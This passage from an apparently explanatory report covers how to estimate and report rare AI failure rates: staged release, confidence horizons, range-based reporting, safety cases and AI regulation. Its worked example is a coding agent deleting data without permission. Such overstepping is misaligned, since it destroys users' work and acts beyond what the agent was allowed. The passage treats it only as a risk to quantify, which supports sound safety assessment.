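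### Releasing a system in stages

A developer can also build confidence by releasing a system to a few users and expanding only if nothing goes wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, calculate how much future use is justified by past use without an accident. They call this amount the confidence horizon.

Their main model starts with a probability that the failure rate is exactly zero and assumes the worst about everything else. For 95% confidence that the next period will have no failures, it requires these prior beliefs:

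| Next period, as a multiple of past use | Prior confidence in a zero rate |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% |
| 1 | 82% |
| 5 | 92% |
| 100 | 95% |

Small steps need much less prior confidence than large ones. For a very large step, nearly all the confidence has to exist beforehand.

The horizon is an amount of use, so growth shortens it in calendar time. With 92% prior confidence and constant use, two months without a failure support ten more. If the number of vehicles grows steadily from zero, two months support only about three more. Many AI products grow faster than that. If use doubles every month, the horizon is always about 2.6 months, because cumulative use reaches six times its present level in that time. A developer can lengthen the horizon by limiting growth. In one of the simulated fleets Bishop and colleagues studied, adding 3 vehicles a month for a year before moving to 10 a month kept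 the horizon above 15 months, while starting at 10 a month reduced it to 10 months.

It is hard to defend a claim that a language model's failure rate is zero, but a very low rate can approximate zero for a limited time. Bishop and colleagues suggest this approximation for early road tests, as long as the expected number of failures at that rate is negligible. If negligible means 0.01, a target rate of 1 failure in a million uses is low enough for only 10,000 uses. A billion uses would require a target of 1 in 100 billion. Staged release is therefore most useful for severe failures that a developer has strong reasons to think are almost impossible. For milder failures, the developer can count them at each stage and update the estimate.

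The method also depends on early users resembling later ones and on someone noticing each failure.

### What to report

A reader should be able to see where an estimate came from and what would change it. For an agent that might delete data, a report using the test and expert estimates from the previous section could look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Definition | Probability that one coding task in the first 90 days after release ends with the named model version deleting data without permission, as confirmed by reviewers |
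| Tests alone | Median 10 per million, 95th percentile 440 |
| Experts alone | Median 1 per million, 95th percentile 21 |
| Combined, average with scored weights | Median 3.4 per million, 90% range 0.09 to 240 |
| Expected failures | About 85 in a million tasks |
| Most important assumption | Whether the two sources are independent and correctly state their own uncertainty |

The expected number, which is 25 times the median, is the figure to use for planning the staff's incident workload or the cost of incidents.

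The separate estimates show that most of the concern comes from the tests. The last row shows how much the result depends on how the estimates are combined, since precision weighting gives about 7 expected failures instead of 85 if both parts of the assumption hold. A developer who reported only the lower figure would hide this twelvefold difference.

A conservative bound should be stated with the prior belief it depends on: "Given 90% prior confidence that the rate is below 1 in a million, 7,500 clean tests support 95% confidence that it is below 1 in 10,000." The expected failure rate requires a separate calculation, because Zhao and colleagues warn that the most pessimistic prior for one quantity may be too optimistic for another. After 7,500 clean tests, the highest expected rate consistent with the panel's belief is about 6.2 per million. After 30,000, it is 2.3 per million, but reusing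 the prior from the confidence calculation would underestimate it at 1.6 per million.

### Ranges or single probabilities

Lohn (2026) argues in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that a single probability hides the difference between randomness and ignorance. Suppose you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. At least one side and at most four have a star, so the probability of rolling one is between one in six and four in six. A natural estimate, based on the sides you have seen, is one in three.

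Lohn recommends reporting the first two figures, which Dempster–Shafer theory calls Belief and Plausibility. Belief measures the evidence for an outcome, and Plausibility is one minus the evidence against it. An expert who gives a 25% chance of catastrophe might have strong evidence on both sides, with a Belief and a Plausibility of 0.25. Another who gives the same 25% might have almost no evidence, with a Belief of 0.001 and a Plausibility of 0.997. A policymaker might respond to the second expert by funding research before deciding anything else.

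Single probabilities have practical advantages. A developer choosing between two safeguards can compare the expected failures under each, while two wide, overlapping ranges may not show which is better. Analysts can also score probabilities against outcomes, and Lohn accepts that people have had more practice at estimating and calibrating them. Different rules for combining Belief and Plausibility can also give different results. If one expert assigns 15% to a catastrophe and another assigns 20%, and both assign the rest to no catastrophe, one standard rule gives a combined Plausibility of 0.042 and another gives 0.32.

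The criticism applies more to a single probability of catastrophe than to a distribution for a failure rate. The rate accounts for the randomness of failures, and the width of the distribution shows how uncertain the rate itself is. Lohn objects that distributions often assume a shape that nobody can justify. Conservative Bayesian inference avoids assuming such a shape and still follows the ordinary rules of probability. In the AI example, the panel's belief and 7,500 tests without a failure are consistent with any confidence from 95% to 100%, so the analyst reports 95%.

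For rare AI failures, it is usually best to report a range together with the expected number of failures. It is also worth asking every panel two questions that Lohn suggests: how strong is the evidence that this will happen, and how strong is the evidence that it won't?

### Safety cases and regulation

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Jackson and colleagues say that safety cases should use the results of quantitative risk models as evidence, and are not meant to estimate likelihood themselves.

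A bound on a failure rate can support one claim in a safety case, but confidence in the whole argument also depends on the other claims. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examined part of a case that a model could not help with cyberattacks. That part had seven components, all of which had to hold. Reaching 95% confidence overall required about 99.3% confidence in each component. If the components were independent, 95% confidence in each would give only about 70% overall.

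The same arithmetic applies to a test result. Suppose a developer is 95% confident in a bound if the test is valid, and 90% confident that the test is valid. If an invalid test provides no support, overall confidence in the bound is only about 86%. Barrett and colleagues note that a developer can support a weaker claim with more confidence. For example, "the rate is below 1 in 10,000" is easier to defend than "the model will not do this". They also suggest that independent arguments for the same claim could reduce the confidence needed in each argument.

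Regulators in other industries disagree about whether to require such numbers. According to Bishop and colleagues, Western aviation authorities accept proof of good development practice instead of asking for statistical evidence about design faults in software. The UK's nuclear regulator asks for both evidence of good practice and independent checks that include statistical testing. However, the systems it assesses usually have less extreme targets, because each is one of several layers of protection.

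AI rules largely do not specify how developers should estimate risks. California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to assess catastrophic risks, such as events that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and publish the assessments. The Code of Practice under the EU's AI Act calls on its signatories to estimate and model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods. As Jackson and colleagues point out, the Code does not define these methods, and experts have not agreed on what they are. A developer that reports a failure rate under the Code must therefore choose its own method and explain why a regulator should accept it.
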